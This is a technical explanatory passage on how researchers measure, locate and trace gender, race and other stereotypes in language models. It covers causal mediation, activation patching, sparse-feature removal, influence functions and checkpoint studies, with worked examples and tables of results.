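Methods that don't use labels often rely on word lists instead. The lists used by Cyberey and colleagues include "she", "girl" and the symbol ♀, with their male counterparts, but not "mother" or "waitress". They also have no terms for nonbinary people. If a model answers "nonbinary", the probabilities for the female and male words are both low, so the prompt counts as neutral and helps define the zero point, rather than nonbinary being represented as a gender.

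The choice of threshold affects some methods more than others. When Cyberey and colleagues varied their cut-off between 0.01 and 0.3, the bias remaining in each model changed by less than 0.05. In the study of novels, a feature had to be active in at least 5 and at most 150 of the prompts, with an activation above 5. Only 523 of nearly 30,000 features met these conditions. The excluded features may represent themes that no prompt touched on, such as religion or education, and the method would miss them.

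A person also has to judge which associations are stereotypes. A link between marriage and wealth fairly describes many nineteenth-century plots but could be harmful in a system that assesses loan applications, and the features look the same in both cases. The automatic search for bias-sensitive words had the same limitation, since it flagged insults along with the names of groups.

Methods that examine one trait at a time can also miss biases against combinations of traits. Cyberey and colleagues warn that a model may appear fair on each trait but still treat a subgroup unfairly. For example, it may be fair to women and to Black people on average but not to Black women. H-SAL might catch some of these cases because it does not separate the traits, but Shao and colleagues measured the gaps for each trait separately.

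Checking the result is the hardest step without labels. A website that used H-SAL without knowing its users' countries could not tell whether it had closed the gap, as on Stack Overflow, or barely changed it, as on the English site. Labels from a small sample of volunteers would help with traits that somebody thought to ask about. For other traits, researchers could plant an unusual association in a model's training text and see whether colleagues who did not know about it could find it.

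## Locating a stereotype inside the network

A language model computes its answer in many steps, and a stereotype may affect the answer at only some of them. If researchers could find those steps, they could change them and leave the rest of the model alone. A probe is not enough to find them, because researchers need to know which parts of the network change the answer when altered.

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to the vector for every word. Attention heads add information from other words, so the vector for "she" can include information from "nurse". A small network that processes each word separately adds the rest. A neuron is a single number in these computations. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and its vectors have 768 numbers.

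### Direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis separates the routes by which a treatment works. A drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches that lead patients to take aspirin, which may affect the disease too. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to gender bias. The treatment was a change to the input, and the mediator, like the aspirin in the drug example, was a neuron or attention head.

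For the prompt "The nurse said that", they measured the stereotype by the ratio

y = p(he) / p(she)

In their example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so y was about 0.14. After they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 percent, and y was about 13.1. The total effect of the change is

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1 ≈ 93

The direct effect is the change in the model's output when "man" replaces "nurse" in the sentence but a chosen component keeps the value it had for "nurse". The indirect effect is the change when "nurse" stays in the sentence but the component takes the value it would have had for "man". A large indirect effect means that much of the change caused by swapping the words passes through that component.

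The group tested neurons on 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 occupations. In GPT-2 small, changing 4 percent of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them, and more than half of that 4 percent were in the word embeddings or the first layer. They tested attention heads on WinoBias sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", comparing the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". Changing 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as changing all of them, and the first six that the search selected were in the middle layers. One of the most influential heads linked the pronoun to the person the stereotype suggests, while another linked it to the other person.

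The heads worked largely independently, since their separate effects added up to within about 11 percent of their joint effect. The neurons were much less independent. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects added up to 4.0, but changing them all together had an effect of 112.3, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed most of the effect.

These experiments located gender in general as well as the stereotype. If the model had no stereotype about nurses, y(nurse) would be 1, but the total effect would still be about 12, because "man" is male by definition. The components that carry the change may therefore also carry factual gender, and editing them could damage the representation of "queen" along with that of "nurse". The group also replaced occupations with "person" and measured the probability of "they". In GPT-2 medium, this effect was spread much more evenly over the layers,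 which suggested to them that the model had no distinct representation of gender-neutral reference.

### Activation patching

Measuring an indirect effect means copying a value from one run of the model into another, which is known as activation patching. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used a version with three runs to find where a model recalls facts. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, applied it to stereotypes about gender, race and professions from StereoSet. One of their examples is "Italy is known for being full of lazy people", which they compare with the same sentence containing "diligent". The runs are as follows:

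1. In the clean run, the model processes both sentences normally, and the researchers store its internal vectors for every word at every layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vector for "Italy", so that the model has little information about which country the sentence describes.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but put back one stored vector, at one word and one layer. The model then computes everything that follows as usual.

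In each run, they measure the preference for the stereotype as log p(stereotyped sentence) − log p(anti-stereotyped sentence), adjusted for length and averaged over many pairs. The normalised indirect effect is the share of the lost preference that the restored vector brings back:

NIE = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the preference is 0.50 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.30 in the restored run. Then

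NIE = (0.30 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.20 / 0.40 = 0.5

so restoring that one vector recovers half of the preference. A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means none, and a negative value means that the vector pushes the other way. The 0.10 that remains in the corrupted run probably has little to do with Italy. It could arise because "lazy" is a commoner word than "diligent", for example, and the formula subtracts it.

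The values for different places need not add up to 1, because the same information passes through one layer after another, and restoring it at any of several layers may bring back most of the preference. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* points out that restoring the last word's vector at the last layer always recovers the full answer, so a high value there doesn't show where the answer came from. The study's informative result was an earlier peak. GPT-2 XL gave the correct completion of 1,000 known facts an average probability of 27.0 percent. With noise on the subject's name, restoring a single vector at the end of the name, around the 15th layer, brought the probability back up to 15.0 percent.

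Yahia and colleagues also copied vectors between base models and their post-trained versions to see whether post-training had changed how the models represent stereotypes.

### Different tests point to different layers

Patching every word at every layer takes many runs. Attribution patching estimates the result from the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as one nudges each internal number:

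effect ≈ gradient × (clean value − corrupted value)

Tumurchuluun and colleagues compared this estimate with probes in their three models. The probes predicted whether a text about, say, a grandfather and grandson ended with the correct answer or the stereotyped one. In Llama 3.1, they performed best at layer 15 of 32, but the estimated influence on the output was greatest at the last layer. In all three models, the distance between the two peaks was 36 to 53 percent of the model's depth. Part of this gap is expected, because anything that affects the output has to pass through the last layer.

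*It's How You Ask* (2026) describes patching experiments that used 1,034 pairs of prompts to test the effect of gender-associated phrasing in a 28-layer model. Patching the first eight layers changed the output most, by 6.4 to 6.6 on a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. But patching layer 22 still changed it by 5.4, so the effect was not confined to the early layers. The measure also includes changes in the output that are unrelated to stereotypes.

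A feature's layer also doesn't help predict how removing the feature will change bias. Tumurchuluun and colleagues switched off sparse-autoencoder features one at a time and measured bias on a separate set of stereotypes. Depth explained less than 0.2 percent of the variation in the change in bias. In one set of features for Llama, removing those selected for disability made the model more stereotyped on average, while in a set for Gemma it made the model less so. Depending on the feature set, 43 to 63 percent of the removals lowered bias, and 1.8 to 9.6 percent lowered it significantly. At the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5 percent, so some sets may contain few real reductions. No feature had a stable effect across social categories.

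### Removing sparse features from Gemma

Removing many features at once can have a larger effect. Shan and Mueller (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tested whether this could reduce stereotypes in Gemma-2-9B without damaging its ability to recognise demographic groups. They gave the model lists of eight words and asked it to write a label after each. For 400 first names, the label was a race or a gender, and a correct answer counted as legitimate recognition. For 41 professions, the label was a race, a gender or a level of education. Since no profession has a race or gender by definition, a consistent answer counted as a stereotype.

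They chose the features to remove in two main ways. Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to the probability of the model's answer:

effect of f = log p(answer) − log p(answer with f set to 0)

The correlation method instead identifies features whose activity rises or falls with a particular label, whether or not they influence the answer. For each method, the researchers set the top 100 features in every layer to zero while the model ran.

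The bias score measures how far the model's labels for each profession depart from a reference distribution. For race and gender, the reference gives every label an equal share. For education, it comes from American labour statistics. A score of 0 means the labels match the reference exactly.

| Bias in labels for professions | Features chosen by | Score before | Score after | Change | Accuracy on names |
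|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Attribution | 0.910 | 0.599 | −34% | 94.9% → 92.9% |
| Race | Correlation | 0.910 | 1.125 | +24% | 94.9% → 95.2% |
| Gender | Attribution | 0.686 | 0.644 | −6% | 87.3% → 88.0% |
| Gender | Correlation | 0.686 | 0.656 | −4% | 87.3% → 87.5% |
| Education | Attribution | 1.692 | 2.969 | +75% | – |
| Education | Correlation | 1.692 | 1.172 | −31% | – |

For race and gender, the table shows the effect of removing features that the researchers found with the lists of names. Removing the features found by attribution reduced the race stereotype by a third and lowered accuracy in recognising names by two points. Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition rely on separate mechanisms. However, the effect depends on which features are removed. When they used correlation on the lists that paired professions with races, removing the features lowered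 accuracy on names to 81.1 percent and raised the race score.

The whole 6 percent reduction in the average gender score may come from about three changed answers out of some 330. Each profession appeared only eight times, and most professions' scores did not change. The drops for cook (0.59), CEO (0.54) and supervisor (0.54) account for nearly all of the reduction. With logarithms to base 2, which the size of the highest race score implies, a score drops by 0.54 when one of eight identical answers switches gender, and by 0.59 when one of seven does. The changes for race were broader. The scores of sheriffs, engineers, cashiers and developers each fell by about 1 or more, although those of janitors and carpenters rose.

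A separate test gives better evidence on gender. In 240 sentences from the WinoGender data set, the pronoun contradicts the usual gender of the occupation. Removing features chosen by attribution from every other layer raised the model's accuracy in resolving these pronouns from 69.6 to 79.6 percent, and its accuracy on all 720 sentences from 78.5 to 81.4 percent. But removing features chosen by correlation raised accuracy on the 240 sentences almost as much, to 78.6 percent, so this test gives little reason to prefer either method. Removing randomly selected features would show how much the selection matters.

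Education turned out differently because the model needs information about which jobs require which qualifications. After Shan and Mueller removed the features chosen by attribution, the model answered "Bachelor" for almost everything. It had given teachers a bachelor's degree in 75 percent of cases and a master's in the rest, and now gave them a bachelor's every time. A master's had been its most common answer for counsellors, but it no longer gave that answer at all. Removing the features chosen by correlation spread the answers out, which brought the average closer to the labour statistics but made the answers for lawyers worse. The model had given every lawyer a doctoral degree, the category closest to an American law degree, and now gave 29 percent of them only a bachelor's.

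The success with race also depended on the format of the prompt. When the researchers asked for the label before the word instead of after it, every method they tried for race increased the stereotype and lowered accuracy on names. This makes it doubtful that they had found a general mechanism for racial stereotypes. It is also doubtful because the features with the highest attribution responded to numbers, dates, program code and technical language, not to names or groups. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses formal language as a stand-in for competence, and competence as a clue to race or gender. Many of these features may also have helped the model produce a formatted list, which would explain why removing features chosen by attribution made the output less regular. The output became 30 percent more surprising to a second language model on average, compared with 4 percent when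 the removed features were chosen by correlation.

### Neurons that inform a probe

In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, D'Souza (2026) searched for neurons that carry stereotypes in two smaller models, GPT-2 small and Llama 3.2 1B. D'Souza paired each stereotyped sentence in StereoSet with its anti-stereotyped version and trained a probe on the attention heads' outputs to tell the two apart. The probe was about 73 percent accurate for GPT-2 and 80 percent for Llama.

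D'Souza then ranked the heads by Shapley value, which is the average amount a head adds to the probe's performance when heads are added one at a time in many random orders. D'Souza also ranked the individual neurons within the top tenth of heads. Removing about 5 percent of the neurons reduced the probe's performance to chance.

If these neurons caused the stereotypes, switching them off in the model should have made a clear difference. It made almost none:

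| Model | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55.97 | 55.85 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.22 | 57.68 |

The ideal score is 50. On the half of the test where a single word completes the sentence, GPT-2's score fell only from 61.78 to 61.68.

In another experiment, D'Souza looked for neurons in GPT-2 that were much more active for stereotyped words than for the alternatives. Some were hundreds of thousands of times more active, but such ratios can arise because the activity for an alternative is close to zero. When D'Souza switched off the top neurons one at a time, the likelihood of the stereotyped sentence changed by 0.03 percent or less on average, and in 41 to 51 percent of cases it rose.

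### Why finding information is not finding a cause

D'Souza chose neurons by how useful they were to a probe, while Shan and Mueller used attribution to choose features by their estimated effect on the model's own answer. This difference is one possible explanation for the contrasting results. For example, a probe could use a neuron that indicates whether a sentence is stereotyped, even if no later layer of the model uses it. Removing that neuron would stop the probe from detecting the stereotype but leave the model's output unchanged.

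A small effect does not prove that a neuron is irrelevant, however. Suppose two neurons carry the same information and later layers can use either. Removing one alone changes nothing, but removing both changes the answer. Tests of single neurons can therefore understate their importance, as in Vig and colleagues' study, where the neurons' joint effect was far larger than the sum of their separate effects. D'Souza favours an explanation of this kind. A probe could already detect stereotypes with 73 percent accuracy in GPT-2's word embeddings, before the first layer. Because each layer adds to the vectors it receives instead of replacing them, that early signal can bypass the removed neurons and reach the output.

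The two studies also differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the selection criterion. Shan and Mueller used a larger model and sparse features, and removed 100 features from every layer. D'Souza removed about 400 neurons and measured the likelihood of sentences rather than answers to a prompt. Removing the features chosen by correlation made racial stereotypes worse and improved the score for education, which does not fit a simple rule that features carrying information are harmless to remove.

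D'Souza suggests that mixed meanings are another reason for the small effect. If one neuron serves several unrelated concepts, removing it deletes only a little of the stereotype and damages other things, so sparse features should be better targets. Two arguments from late 2026 challenge the premise that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimates that about nine in ten neurons in one open model have a single main function. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* reports that neurons seldom contribute two unrelated concepts at the same time. If this holds generally, researchers could look for stereotypes directly in the neurons, and duplicated information would explain D'Souza's result better than mixed meanings would.

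### Gender by layer, before and after debiasing

Even a reliable map of where a model encodes gender does not show how to reduce stereotypes in its output. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) maps where BERT, RoBERTa and the document-search model JINA encode gender. It uses the biographies in Bias in Bios and measures how far a probe at each layer can compress the list of people's genders. Without any information about the people, recording the gender of 1,000 of them takes 1,000 bits. If a probe's predictions reduce this to 50 bits, the compression is 20. Probes score higher if they are more accurate or learn from fewer examples.

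The models followed a similar pattern. Gender became harder to read over the early and middle layers, at some point harder than in an untrained network of the same design, and then much easier. It was easiest in the last layer, where compression reached about 23 in both sizes of BERT.

The effect of debiasing depended on when the researchers applied it:

| Model | Treatment | Compression in the last layer |
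|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | None | 23.08 |
| BERT-large | Counterfactual augmentation during pre-training | 11.98 |
| BERT-large | Counterfactual augmentation afterwards | 20.34 |
| BERT-base | None | 23.47 |
| BERT-base | Extra dropout afterwards | 24.63 |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training to make it rely less on chance associations. In BERT-base, it made gender slightly easier to detect in the last layer's vectors, even though the model's scores on three bias tests improved a little. A model's output can therefore become less stereotyped while gender becomes easier to detect in its vectors.

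Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased if gender is clearly easier to read from it than from an untrained network. This definition does not separate stereotypes from facts about a person's gender. A biography usually refers to its subject as "he" or "she", and a model that encodes the pronoun will score highly even if it has no stereotypes about surgeons or nurses. The high compression in the last layer may therefore reflect little more than information about who the text describes.

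After the researchers further trained the models to predict occupations from the biographies, gender became much harder to read, especially in the last layers. It was often harder to read than in a network that had received only this training. They suggest that much of the bias that remains in such a system comes from the classifier on top of the language model, in which case editing the model's own layers would not remove it.

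## Tracing a stereotype to the training data

A model learns its stereotypes from text, so researchers can also look for the documents responsible. They could test a document by deleting it, training the model again and checking whether the stereotype is weaker. Testing each of a million documents this way would require training a million models, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the result without retraining. Others change many documents at once and retrain, or compare copies of a model saved at different points in training.

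### Differential bias

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, developed such an estimate for GloVe word vectors. They define the differential bias of a document p as

ΔB(p) = B(w) − B(w̃)

where w stands for the vectors trained on all the text, w̃ for the vectors trained without p, and B for any measure of bias. A positive value means that the document adds to the bias, and a negative value means that it counteracts it.

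Their measure was the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares four lists of words. To test whether the vectors associate science with men and the arts with women, it uses eight science words, eight arts words, eight male words and eight female words. For each science or arts word c, let g(c) be its average cosine similarity to the male words minus its average cosine similarity to the female words. The effect size is then

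B = (average g for science − average g for arts) / standard deviation of g over all sixteen words

Suppose g averages 0.05 for science words and −0.03 for arts words, with a standard deviation of 0.08. The effect size is then 1. An effect size of 0 would mean that the two sets of words lean equally towards men.

### Estimating the new vectors without retraining

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one altered or left out a training example. When training ends at the lowest possible loss, the examples pull the model's parameters in different directions and the pulls cancel out. Taking one example away upsets this balance, and the parameters shift until it is restored. For the removal of one example z out of n, the estimate is

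θ̃ ≈ θ + (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ is the list of parameters, ∇L(z, θ) is the slope of the loss on z, and H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves. The sharper the curve, the less the parameters move.

For example, a model might have a single parameter, chosen to minimize its mean squared distance from the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. The best value is their average, 3. At that value the slope for the number 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6, and H is 2, so the estimate after removing the 6 is 3 + ¼ × (−6)/2 = 2.25. Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives 2. The estimate is too high because it uses the curvature for all four examples rather than the three that remain. The error becomes negligible when one example is a tiny part of the data, so the method suits small deletions from large collections.

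GloVe chooses its vectors by minimising

J = Σ f(X_ij) (w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X_ij)²

where the sum runs over all pairs of words, and X_ij is a weighted count of how often word j appears near word i. As in word2vec, w_i is a word's own vector and u_j is a word's vector in its role as a neighbour. The numbers b_i and c_j are adjustments for each word, and f gives more weight to common pairs. For the larger of the group's two collections, H would have about 86 million rows and as many columns, far too many to work with.

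Brunet and colleagues made the problem manageable by treating u, b and c as fixed when they estimated the effect of a deletion. Each word's vector then has its own separate part of the loss, and H splits into one small block per word, with 200 rows and 200 columns. Deleting a document means subtracting its counts from X, which gives new counts X̃. The new vector for word i is approximately

w̃_i ≈ w_i − H_i⁻¹ [g_i(X̃) − g_i(X)]

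where g_i(X) = Σ_j 2 f(X_ij)(w_i · u_j + b_i + c_j − log X_ij) u_j is the slope for that word, and H_i = Σ_j 2 f(X_ij) u_j u_jᵀ is its curvature. Because the science and arts test depends on only 32 words, the program updates just those of the 32 whose counts the deletion changes and then recalculates the effect size. It can do this for every document in a single pass.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

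The group tested the method on 29,344 articles from the Simple English Wikipedia and on 1.4 million articles from 20 years of the New York Times. The initial effect sizes for the science and arts test were 0.957 on Wikipedia and 1.14 on the Times. For comparison, they also tested a harmless association, whether musical instruments are closer than weapons to pleasant words.

The group removed sets of 10 to 10,000 articles, because random variation between training runs would have hidden the effect of removing almost any single article. GloVe starts from random numbers, and the effect size for science and the arts varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.15. Forty sets contained the articles that the method had ranked as increasing or decreasing the bias most, and 36 contained random articles. The group trained five new embeddings with each set removed.

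The predicted and actual effect sizes after the targeted removals agreed closely, with an r² between 0.986 and 0.997 depending on the collection and the test. Removing a targeted set changed the bias significantly in 38 of 40 cases, compared with 2 of 36 for random sets, about as many as chance would produce. The predicted effects were too small when the removal reversed the bias, but they still ranked the sets correctly.

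Removing a small share of the articles changed the measured bias substantially. On Wikipedia, removing the ten articles that the method ranked as most bias-increasing lowered the effect size by 40 percent, while removing ten chosen by a simpler method based on word counts lowered it by only 4 percent. In the New York Times, removing 1,000 articles, or 0.07 percent of the total, reversed the association of science with men. The same articles also contributed to bias in other algorithms. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe lowered the effect size in word2vec vectors from 1.35 to 0.11.

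### What the influential articles contain

Of the 50 most influential New York Times articles, most were understandably connected to the stereotype. Those that increased the bias included obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of a scientific academy, almost all of them men. Those that decreased it included a report on the unequal pay and recognition of women in astronomy, and several articles on hormone therapy. A few had the opposite effect from what their content suggested. Some contained only synonyms of the test's science or arts words, so a search for articles that mention "she" together with "physics" would have missed them.

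Many of these articles are accurate reports about real people, so deleting an astronomer's obituary removes facts about the astronomer along with a small contribution to the stereotype. Selecting documents by their effect on a bias score does not separate facts from stereotypes any better than removing a direction from the vectors does.

The test's sensitivity to rare words also helps explain why so few deletions reversed the result. Many of the influential articles were about astronomy or contained "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists. A rare word's vector is learned from few examples, so a handful of documents can change it substantially. The rarer a test word was, the more the deletions moved it relative to the others (r² = 0.828). Brunet and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this to manipulate the score. A reversal after deleting 0.07 percent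 of the articles is therefore weak evidence that so few articles cause the stereotype in the vocabulary as a whole.

### Using the scores to reduce bias

Instead of deleting biased documents, one can count them for less. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, compares this to the way historians judge the reliability of a source. The method takes each document's differential bias β and adjusts the co-occurrence counts to

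X′ = X − β X_doc

where X_doc contains the counts from that document. Text with a positive β loses some of its weight, and text with a negative β gains some. The program then applies the formula of Brunet and colleagues to update the vectors of the test words.

On the Simple English Wikipedia, the effect size for science and the arts fell from 0.577 to 0.461, and the one for instruments and weapons fell from 1.04 to 0.964. Accuracy on an analogy test stayed at about 35 percent. These improvements are modest, and McGovern did not test their statistical significance. Brunet and colleagues had measured initial effect sizes of 0.957 and 0.108, respectively, on the same collection with nearly the same settings, so the two studies' initial measurements differ by much more than the method changed them. The update changes only the words on the test's lists, so it would not alter "nurse" or "engineer".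 Each further stereotype needs a new list and a new run.

Silva, Chopra and Gombolay (2022), in *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations*, extended influence functions to neural networks that learn one task and face a test on another. Earlier versions for deep networks assumed the same loss in training and testing. A network that learns word vectors by predicting neighbouring words has one loss for that task, whereas WEAT measures something else. The group showed that one can combine the two:

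influence of z on B = −∇B(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The right-hand part, H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ), comes from the training loss and describes how the parameters would move if example z had slightly more weight. The slope ∇B(θ) converts that movement into a change in the bias score.

To check the formula, they trained a network to sort artificial data into three clusters and retrained it without each point in turn. In the three clusters, the correlation between predicted and actual influence was above 0.8 for 100, 52 and 44 percent of the points. For the ordinary formula, which uses the same loss in training and testing, the figures were 100, 38 and 36 percent.

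They then trained word vectors on Wikipedia sentences that editors had marked as having a biased point of view, and found the sentences that most increased or decreased four WEAT scores. To debias the vectors, they trained further on the sentences that reduced the bias and reversed the training steps for those that increased it. The table compares the result with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, which subtracts a direction from the vectors.

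| Association tested | Original effect size | Direction removed | Training on influential sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and career | 0.48 | 0.008 | 0.01 |
| Gender and mathematics | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Gender and the arts | −0.43 | −0.04 | 0.01 |
| Race and pleasantness | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.02 |

The result for race is the most useful, because the older method relied on a short list of words and so found a poor direction to subtract. But Silva and colleagues chose the sentences by their effect on the same scores that the table reports, so scores near zero do not show that the stereotype is gone from other words.

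One of the sentences that lowered the score for gender and mathematics contrasts programming languages designed around computation with Alice, which is designed around storytelling and therefore, according to the sentence, appeals more to female students. That claim is itself a stereotype, but the sentence lowers the score because it places "female" near technical words. The influence calculation, like the vectors, depends on which words appear together.

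The method also found indirect connections. In a version of the text that editors had neutralised, two of the most influential sentences for the race test defined Islamophobia and Jewish self-hatred, and neither contains a name from the test. In these vectors, African American names were about twice as close to the religious terms as European American names were (0.12 compared with 0.06), so sentences that linked religion with hatred had also affected the names. A person reading through the data would probably not have noticed these sentences.

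### Influence estimates for language models

The calculation was fast for GloVe because each word has its own vector and its own part of the loss. In a transformer-based large language model, nearly every document affects the same shared parameters, so H does not split into small blocks. For a model with a billion parameters, H would have a billion rows and a billion columns. Even for GloVe, Brunet and colleagues judged a standard approximation too slow, because its running time grows with the number of examples multiplied by the number of parameters.

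Researchers have applied influence functions to the pre-training data of language models with further approximations, but the estimates are less dependable. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, note that such methods sometimes find relevant documents no better than BM25, a search method that takes little compute and ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Influence methods can also assign high influence to documents that do not express the fact in question.

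Checking the estimates is also difficult, because retraining a large model even once is expensive and the result varies. When Nadkarni and colleagues repeated a stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same text in the same order, they got slightly different models. They attribute the differences to how the work is divided among processors. This variation would hide an effect as small as that of one document. The calculation also needs the full training data, which many developers do not publish.

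### Swapping pronouns during pre-training

Intervening on many documents avoids these problems because the effect is large enough to measure directly. In 2023, the developers of Pythia, a family of openly documented language models, swapped masculine and feminine pronouns in the text used late in pre-training and found less gender bias afterwards. *Rewriting History* applies the same idea at an early stage with OLMo 2, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI.

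Nadkarni and colleagues first tested a saved copy of the model on WinoBias sentences, asking which of two people a pronoun referred to. They kept the sentence pairs for which the model was right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it did not. Next they searched the stretch of training text used just before that copy was saved for documents that mentioned the occupations in those pairs. In these documents they swapped every pronoun that fitted the stereotype for the opposite one, changing "she" to "he" for nurses, for example. They then went back to the copy from the start of that stretch and trained it on the edited text and, as a control, on the original text, three times each.

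| Model | Stereotype | Sentence pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | Male | 82 | 12.1% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 1B | Female | 91 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Male | 29 | 7.7% | 0.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Female | 18 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

In all four cases, the gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was smaller after training on the edited text than on the original. The 1B model began with the larger gap and improved more. Editing fewer than 1% of the tokens (words or parts of words) was enough to change how the model resolved pronouns, which is direct evidence that the pairing of pronouns and occupations in the text causes some of the bias.

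The experiment is better suited to showing a cause than to debiasing a model. The edit replaces one imbalance with its opposite, whereas counterfactual augmentation keeps both versions. The edit also changes every matching pronoun in the document, whether or not it refers to the nurse, so a page about a named woman would call her "he". The researchers did not test how this affected factual gender or how long the edit's effect on the stereotype lasts. For the 1B model, the edited stretch ended at step 6,000 of about 1.9 million training steps, and training on the original text after that would probably restore much of the stereotype.

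The group used the same procedure to study facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. In one stretch of training, they replaced the documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer, 0.5 to 4.7 percent of the total. The model became less accurate on facts it would otherwise have learned by then, but its accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what it would get by always giving the most common answer. To prevent the learning completely, they had to replace every document that mentioned either one, 17 to 44 percent of the total. A model thus learns facts partly from words that occur together, as it does stereotypes, and the text in one stretch of training explains only part of what it knows.

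### When stereotypes appear

Yahia and colleagues, whose patching experiments appeared in the previous section, compared language models at different stages of training instead of editing text. They used more than 780 saved copies, or checkpoints, from before training to the end of post-training. The main series came from OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters and from Pythia 1B. They tested them on StereoSet and a revised version of CrowS-Pairs with 1,677 sentence pairs, adjusting each sentence's probability for its length in bytes on both tests.

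The table shows CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B. Mid-training is a shorter stage between pre-training and post-training.

| Checkpoint | Tokens of text so far | Overall | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0 | 46.1 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 20.7 |
| Step 10,000 | 21 billion | 54.9 | 59.7 | 55.5 | 34.2 |
| Step 130,000 | 273 billion | 58.1 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 43.2 |
| End of pre-training | 4 trillion | 59.7 | 64.7 | 59.4 | 43.2 |
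| End of mid-training | 4.05 trillion | 59.7 | 62.2 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| After post-training | – | 59.7 | 65.6 | 56.3 | 44.1 |

By step 130,000, 6.8 percent of the way through pre-training, OLMo 2's overall score had made 88 percent of its total rise. Nearly two thirds of the rise came in the first 0.5 percent of pre-training. These percentages of training are a poor guide to other models, however, because OLMo 2 is trained on so much text. In Pythia 1B, which has a much shorter training run, about 60 percent of the rise had happened after 6.3 percent of training. The two models are similar when compared by amount of text, since both had made roughly 60 to 65 percent of their rise after about 20 billion tokens.

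The untrained model's scores show that 50 is not always the neutral point. Before it had learned anything about religion, the model preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 20.7 percent of the religion pairs. An untrained model treats all tokens as about equally likely, so its preference probably depends on how each sentence divides into tokens and bytes. Training raised the religion score by more than 20 points, to 44.1, although a score below 50 looks anti-stereotyped. The gender score was already 56.9 before training, so its final distance from 50 overstates what the model learned from text.

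### Co-occurrence in the training text

Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes early because stereotypes are frequent patterns, which a model picks up along with the rest of the language. In OLMo 2 1B, overall bias scores rose with a measure of how well the model predicts the last word of a passage, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.96. This is weak evidence by itself, because any two quantities that rise quickly and then level off will correlate.

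A second test compares individual sentence pairs. For each pair, the researchers used samples of each model's training text to compute

ΔPMI = PMI(group, stereotyped word) − PMI(group, anti-stereotyped word)

where PMI, or pointwise mutual information, is log [P(i, j) / P(i)P(j)], the same quantity that shapes word vectors. They counted two words as occurring together if they were within 40 words of each other. If "Italy" appears near "lazy" twice as often as chance predicts, and near "diligent" exactly as often as chance predicts, ΔPMI is 1 with logarithms to base 2.

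In the untrained models, ΔPMI had no positive correlation with the preference for the stereotyped sentence. From step 2,000 onwards, the two were significantly correlated in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B on both tests, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. In OLMo, the correlation stayed fairly stable through the later stages. This pattern fits the explanation well but is only correlational. The pronoun swaps provide interventional evidence, at least for gender and occupation.

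### Random seeds and sources of text

A random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. Yahia and colleagues compared ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differed only in their seeds. Overall CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.84 to 52.77, a spread of about 4 points, but scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.83 to 65.28, a spread of about 19 points.

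That larger spread amounts to 14 sentence pairs, because the test has only 72 pairs about physical appearance. If each model had chosen at random in every pair, with a 57 percent chance of picking the stereotype, the standard deviation between models would have been 5.8 points, close to the actual 5.9. The small sample could therefore account for the spread, so the result is weak evidence on whether seeds affect this stereotype more than others. A difference of several points on a small category is also not evidence that one model is fairer. Choosing a good seed would not help much, since different seeds scored closest to 50 on CrowS-Pairs and on StereoSet.

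The researchers also compared 25 models, each with a billion parameters and trained on a different mixture of text. The table gives some of the scores. Dolma 1.7 combines several kinds of sources, while the other two collections come mainly from web pages.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2 | 61.0 |
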